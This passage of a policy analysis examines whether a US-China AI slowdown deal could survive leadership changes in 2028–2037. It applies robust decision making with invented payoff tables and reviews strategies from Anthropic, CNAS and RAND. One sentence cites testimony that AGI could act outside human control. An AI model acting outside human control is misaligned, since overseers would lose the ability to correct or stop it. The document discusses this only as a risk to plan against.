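- They raise the permitted level of AI capability together, then stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.
- Researchers use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe before anyone builds it.

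The paper estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That would keep the temptation to cheat, *T* in the model above, fairly low.

Plan A also tries to deter both sides from leaving the deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if the deal collapsed, the two sides should destroy the data centers built since it began, because otherwise they would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. To make the threat of destruction credible, the plan puts Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Friedman objects that vulnerable data centers could tempt either side to strike first during a false alarm.

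The plan depends heavily on who becomes president in 2029. Astral Codex Ten says that the American government in the scenario makes only good choices, while other governments pursue their own interests. One commenter there thinks only a right-wing president could make the deal, much as only Nixon could have opened relations with China. Another, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, doubts that a typical politician would see AI safety and relations with China as one problem, and thinks a president alarmed by AI might take over the AI companies instead.

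An agreement depends less on who leads China at the start. China would be behind in AI in 2029, so any leader would have reason to accept a deal that let Chinese companies catch up. But Friedman argues that the concessions that would attract Beijing are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Chinese leaders might also prefer weaker AI under their own control to inspections that expose military work. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, suspects that China would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it sped up. Inspections would make that harder, though Friedman says that much of the technology needed for them doesn't exist yet.

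Once signed, the deal would have to outlast several leaders. Americans would elect presidents in 2032 and 2036, and the Communist Party would hold congresses in 2032 and 2037. Xi would be 87 by the end of 2040. If his risk of death rises as assumed earlier, he would more likely than not have died by then.

Friedman reports that the plan's own analysis gives the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 6% a year, which the deal could easily withstand in the simple model with *T* at 5. But the risk would probably be uneven. If each of the two elections had a 25% chance of ending the deal, the combined chance would be 44%, nearly as much as the whole estimate.

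The 2032 election looks more dangerous for the deal than the 2036 election. In the scenario, every American starts to receive a share of the wealth from AI in 2033, beginning at $25,000 a year. A candidate in 2032 could attack the deal's costs before most voters had received anything from it, while a president elected in 2036 would have to risk those payments to leave the deal.

A new leader might also want to change the deal without leaving it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no actual procedures for making decisions. If a new president wanted AI to advance faster and Beijing refused, the president might leave the deal unless the two governments had a way to settle the disagreement.

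Plan A or something similar has a 5–20% chance of happening by its authors' estimate, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese developers, who rely heavily on American advances. This approach would require less trust in Xi or his successor, but the American president would have to defend the rules at home before China had agreed to anything.

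### Before a handover or after it?

The best argument for reaching an agreement before January 2029 is that AGI might arrive before then. In July, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and his group has since moved its forecasts earlier. Even if the next president scrapped the agreement, both countries would have had two years of slower, better-monitored development, which would be worthwhile as long as neither side had made concessions it couldn't take back.

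Trump also has an unusual chance to make a deal that both American parties support. With Democrats controlling Congress from January 2027, he could ask both houses to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as Nixon did in 1972 with his first agreement limiting Soviet missiles. If Democrats supported the deal, he would need only a few Republican votes in the Senate. Either a Democratic president or Vance would then find the deal hard to abandon, because Democrats in Congress would have approved it and Trump would have signed it.

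China might wait because a president near the end of his term has less to offer. Obama formally joined the Paris Agreement two months before the 2016 election, and Trump announced a withdrawal the next year. Chinese leaders could reasonably save their largest concessions for the next president, who might be in office until 2037. They might also worry that a rushed agreement would fail and discredit the idea of an AI agreement. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop.

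Waiting for the president who takes office in 2029 to negotiate an agreement wouldn't remove the risk of a handover. The new president would need time to appoint officials and negotiate, so the deal could easily be less than two years old when the 2032 campaign begins. Xi could die or fall ill in the meantime. Chinese law would do little to stop his successor from abandoning the deal, because the legislature that ratifies treaties rarely resists the Party leadership.

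The two governments could negotiate an agreement in stages. Campbell (2026) argues in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping slowdown looks unlikely, but that the two countries may be able to cooperate on AI's most dangerous risks. Friedman suggests starting with common tests for catastrophic capabilities and limited access to civilian data centers, with withdrawal periods and domestic laws to help these measures survive new leaders. Trump and Xi could agree on them before 2029 while their officials draft a larger deal for a successor to finish.

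Washington and Beijing could begin with the incident channel by deciding which events each side must report. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. If the officials who run the channel use it regularly before January 2029, officials in both capitals will already know whom to call when a new US president takes office.

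## How should strategists plan without knowing who will govern?

Strategists can choose first steps that would work acceptably under several different leaders, and decide in advance what news would make them change course. Someone who guesses the next leaders correctly will do better than someone who prepared for several, but preparing for several is still the better choice unless one kind of leader is very likely or a short lead in AI is very valuable.

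### Methods that don't depend on a forecast

Planners usually predict the future and then pick the best response to it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) argues that this works when the predictions are accurate and undisputed. Otherwise, people argue about the forecast instead of the decision, or choose a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong. These problems are worst under "deep uncertainty", when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how likely events are or how actions lead to results. The timing of AGI is a good example, with forecasts ranging from 2027 to 2050.

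In scenario planning, people write a few contrasting futures and work out what each would require of them. This helps officials think about events they would rather ignore, such as Xi's sudden death. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which use scenarios in this way. Participants face an invented AI crisis, and someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. But a handful of scenarios can look arbitrary, or reflect the biases of whoever chose them.

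RAND researchers developed robust decision making to deal with this weakness. Planners first agree on their goals, choices and main uncertainties, then use a computer model to test a plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They use statistical analysis to find what the futures in which the plan fails have in common, then change the plan and test it again. The aim is a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures, though it may be the best in none.

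A water agency in Southern California shows how much regular review and adjustment can improve a plan. The agency's 2005 plan ignored climate change, so RAND tested it in 200 simulated futures. The plan missed its cost goal in about 120 of them, because of a combination of less rain, less of that rain soaking into the ground, and larger-than-expected climate effects on imported water. Keeping the same first steps, but checking supply and demand every five years and correcting any large gap, cut the failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and storage cut them only slightly further, to 25.

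The method can also handle a government whose decisions nobody can predict. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied the share of losses that Congress would cover from 0 to 100%, along with 16 other uncertain quantities. Lempert and colleagues report that the guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any share above zero. Congress renewed it. A strategist who assumes that the next president will keep today's chip controls takes the same risk as the Treasury did.

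RAND's *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) also applied robust decision making to defence, using it to plan a mix of munitions. Nobody has a comparably good model of how a new president or general secretary would behave, so a computer analysis of AI strategy would rest on much weaker foundations than the water study.

Strategists can keep their options open by preferring steps that a later leader can reverse. By that standard, withholding chips from China is safer than selling them, because a later leader can allow sales but can't take back chips already sold. But policies that are easy to reverse can also discourage investment, since companies won't build a factory that depends on a subsidy that might end after an election.

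Planners also need to know when to use the options they have kept. A signpost is an observable event chosen in advance as a reason to revise a plan. In a method that RAND developed for the US Army after the Cold War, planners list the assumptions that must hold for the plan to work, then pick out those that could fail during the plan's lifetime. For each of these, they choose a signpost, along with an action to take now to make the assumption less likely to fail and another to take if it fails anyway.

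### An example with three plans

Suppose an American official has to choose a strategy before knowing whether the next president and the next Chinese leader will be open to an AI agreement. The official could press for a lead, seek a deal at once, or build verification and communication channels first. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the United States. Regret, in brackets, is how far a plan's payoff falls below that of the best plan in the same future. If both leaders are open, seeking a deal is worth 9 and pressing for a lead is worth 3, so pressing for a lead has a regret of 6.

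| Plan | Neither leader open | One open | Both open | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press for a lead | 6 (0) | 4 (2) | 3 (6) | 6 | 5.3 |
| Seek a deal at once | 1 (5) | 5 (1) | 9 (0) | 5 | 2.6 |
| Build verification and channels first | 4 (2) | 6 (0) | 7 (2) | 2 | 4.7 |

Building first is the most robust plan because it is never more than 2 points worse than the best choice. It also has the best worst case, with a lowest payoff of 4.

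The last column assumes a 70% chance that neither leader will be open, a 20% chance that one will and a 10% chance that both will. Pressing for a lead then averages 0.7 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.3, which is 0.6 more than building first. An official who believes those probabilities and cares only about the average should press for a lead. One who builds first gives up 0.6 points on average to avoid the risk of a regret of 6.

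Lempert and colleagues recommend asking what someone would have to believe to prefer one option to another. Compared with building first, pressing for a lead gains 2 points if neither leader is open, loses 2 if one is and loses 4 if both are. It is therefore better on average only when

*P*(neither) > *P*(one) + 2*P*(both)

This requires at least a 50% chance that neither leader will be open. This minimum rises to 55% if there is a 10% chance that both will be. By the same method, seeking a deal at once is better than building first only if there is more than a one-third chance that both leaders will be open.

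Officials can therefore disagree widely about future leaders and still agree on what to do. If one official puts the chance of two closed leaders at 20%, another puts it at 40%, and both put the chance of two open leaders at 10%, both should build first. An official who puts the chance of two closed leaders at 70% should press for a lead, though that official may be no more aggressive than the others. The three should spend their time on the evidence about the next leaders, because that is what they disagree about.

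The choice of payoffs matters as much as the probabilities. Suppose a lead would be decisive against a hostile rival, so pressing for one is worth 11 instead of 6 when neither leader is open. Building first then has a regret of 7 in that future. The largest regret from pressing for a lead is still 6, so pressing becomes the most robust plan.

Ranking plans by their largest regret can also go wrong when someone adds another plan to the list. For example, a secret crash programme might be worth 12 if neither leader is open and nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is 9, so nobody using this rule would choose it. But adding it raises the largest regret of building first to 8 and leaves that of pressing for a lead at 6, so the rule now selects pressing for a lead. An official who preferred that plan could therefore get it chosen by adding the crash programme to the list. Before calling a plan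 robust, planners should check whether it still ranks first when other plans are added.

The table also treats the leaders' attitudes as fixed, although American policy could change them. If building channels moved the probabilities to 40%, 40% and 20%, it would be worth 5.4 on average, slightly more than pressing for a lead at the original probabilities. That is a large change in attitudes for a small gain, so an official shouldn't rely on it.

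Being able to switch plans makes more difference. Suppose the official builds first, learns in 2029 what the new leaders want, and can then move to either of the other plans, with the payoff reduced by 1. The payoffs become 5, 6 and 8. The largest regret falls to 1 and the expected value rises to 5.5, which is better than pressing for a lead even at the pessimistic probabilities. This advantage disappears if switching reduces the payoff by more than 1.25, or if AGI arrives before the official can switch.

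### What published strategies assume about leaders

Anthropic wants the United States to press for a lead. Its *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026) describes one future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and another in which the two countries are neck and neck. The scenarios differ because of what American policymakers do in 2026. Anthropic wants them to tighten chip controls, stop Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, and promote exports of American AI. It supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, but thinks they would go best if the United States had a large lead.

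Anthropic's paper mentions no election or succession, although Americans will elect a president in 2028, the year it describes. In its better scenario, China wouldn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, so a new president would inherit the lead and could lose it by allowing chip sales to China, a serious possibility given Trump's H200 decision. The paper also treats the Communist Party as a single actor with fixed aims. That assumption is fairly safe for technological self-reliance, an aim Xi inherited, but less safe for Beijing's willingness to accept limits on AI. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, and ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, accuses it of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence".

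CNAS organises its advice by who has AGI, in four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is close, one has it, and both have it. It recommends competing and talking at the same time, because it thinks the tension between rivalry and coordination can be managed but not resolved. It wants AGI on the agenda of talks with China, and a good way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models. It also wants the United States to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first.

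Much of this advice would suit any president. But a threat to intervene could affect Xi very differently from a successor in his first month, so a rehearsal that covered only the technology would leave out much that matters. The planners could run it twice, once with each leader.

RAND's work on the geopolitics of AGI includes several conflicting strategies. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States try to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and preserve its leaders' long-term options, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces.

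In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr responds to a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter any of them from seizing AI dominance. He objects that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons, and that nobody could tell when an attack had become necessary. He proposes instead that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States gather better intelligence, keep investing and make its infrastructure more resilient.

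The assumptions in this table are inferences from what each strategy recommends.

| Strategy | What it assumes about future leaders | Which leader could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US presidents keep tight chip controls | A president who trades chips for other concessions |
| CNAS | Both governments can compete and talk at once | A leader who cuts off talks to look strong |
| Frelinger and Mueller | Washington keeps paying for resilience | A president who sees no urgent threat |
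| Mazarr | Leaders recognise that AI is advancing gradually | A leader who thinks a decisive breakthrough is near |

Frelinger and Mueller's approach requires the fewest assumptions about Beijing, because stronger defences help whether China's leader is Xi, a more militant successor or a badly informed one. Mazarr expects leaders on all sides to see that AI progress is gradual and to be calmed by it. That would be hard for a leader who has just taken office, particularly if AI is now speeding up its own development. Mazarr's resilience measures would still be useful if he is wrong.

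Resilience also helps against dangers that don't come from the other government. Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that AGI could help non-experts build dangerous weapons, and that it could act outside human control. Both dangers would remain even if two friendly leaders took office in 2029. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still come out ahead if it suffered less damage from AI accidents and misuse. Spending on resilience is therefore a good first step whether a president wants to race or make a deal.

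### Objections

The argument that robust planning wastes time is strongest if AGI arrives in 2027, because Trump and Xi will probably still be in power and preparing for their successors would do little good. It also depends on a lead being valuable. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that the United States should prepare for a marathon to spread AI through its economy, because no single invention will settle the competition. If so, spending a few months on verification would do the United States little harm.

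Researchers also disagree about whether speed is dangerous in itself. In the RAND collection she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the worst period is the ambiguous one before AGI, when governments can easily misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument is a reason not to let preparations drag on, but better communication would reduce the ambiguity without speeding up the race.

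The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether a preference for plans that do well in many futures relies on unstated probabilities. Counting futures makes sense only if each one deserves some weight, and splitting one future into ten similar ones would change the count. They also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough" when a better option might exist. One reply is to test plans against many sets of probabilities instead of counting futures. In the example above, building first has the highest expected value whenever the chance of two closed leaders is below one-half and the chance of two open ones is below one-third. An official can therefore defend building first without naming exact odds, but must still judge that the odds lie in that range.

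A practical objection is that leaders ignore plans their predecessors made. A new president replaces the White House staff, so the people who chose the signposts may be gone before the events happen. Permanent officials in the agencies could keep the list of signposts and Congress could require regular reports on it, but neither can make a president act on the reports.

### Signposts for 2027–2029

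A signpost is useful only if it could change a decision. An official who sees a 70% chance of two closed leaders and a 10% chance of two open ones should keep pressing for a lead until news lowers the first figure below 55%. A friendly speech probably wouldn't lower it that far, but an agreement to admit inspectors might.

| Date | What to watch | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| January 31, 2027 | Whether AI companies meet the White House accord's deadline for minimum internal standards | If several miss it, stop relying on voluntary pledges and draft binding rules |
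| Autumn 2027 | Whether the 21st Party Congress produces a likely heir to Xi | If it does, get to know the heir's advisers; if not, prepare for an emergency succession |
| End of 2027 | Whether an AI company has automated its own research | If so, seek urgent limits from Trump and Xi; if not, put more effort into measures for the next president |
| January 2028 | Who wins Taiwan's presidential election | If the Democratic Progressive Party wins again, give priority to military crisis channels and chip supplies from outside Taiwan |
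| March 2028 | Whom China's legislature appoints to senior state posts | Rebuild contacts with any ministries that have new leaders |
| Summer 2028 | Both US nominees' advisers and their records on chips and AI safety | Drop preparations that neither nominee would use, and draft a first-month plan for each |
| November 7, 2028 | Who wins the presidency and the Senate | Choose between a treaty, ordinary legislation and executive action |
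| January 20 to April 30, 2029 | Whether the new president keeps the incident channel and current chip licences | If the channel lapses, move talks to scientists and companies |
| End of 2029 | Changes in chip rules and in who runs AI policy | Revise the estimate of how open the president is to an agreement |

The last date is there because a president's first hundred days can be misleading. The most important chip decisions of Trump's first term and of Biden's came about two years in, so a planner who stopped watching in April 2029 could easily miss the next major decision.

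The end of 2027 could matter more than any of the political dates. If a company automates its research by then, the official may not have time to wait for better information about the next leaders. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) warns that events could force leaders to adapt their plans this decade, "if not during this presidential term". The official should therefore have a short proposal ready for Trump and Xi before the end of 2027.

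### Common mistakes

People who deal with Trump and Xi every week can easily forget that someone else may make the next decisions. They might design an agreement around the two men's personal relationship, or assume that a chip policy will last because the current president likes it. Strategists can test a plan by replacing one leader's name with a successor's and seeing which steps still make sense. Xi may well stay beyond 2030, so the plan also has to work if only the American leader changes.

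Waiting for better leaders is just as risky. Suppose a deal now is worth 5, a deal with better successors is worth 9 and one with worse successors is worth 1. If nothing else could go wrong, waiting would be the better choice when the chance of better successors was above 50%. But if there is also a one-in-three chance that AGI arrives first and makes the deal worthless, the chance of better successors has to be above 81%. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate how confident someone should be before turning down a decent offer.

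Treating a government as one person is also a mistake. Trump's own officials disagreed about chip sales in 2026, for example. A plan that includes only "China agrees" or "the president decides" leaves out the officials and companies who would have to carry out the decision and might delay it.

Personal contacts can disappear even when the leader stays. In August 2024 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had a rare meeting in Beijing with General Zhang Youxia, who helped Xi run the armed forces. Sullivan left office five months later when Trump replaced Biden. Zhang has since fallen in a purge, though Xi is still in power.
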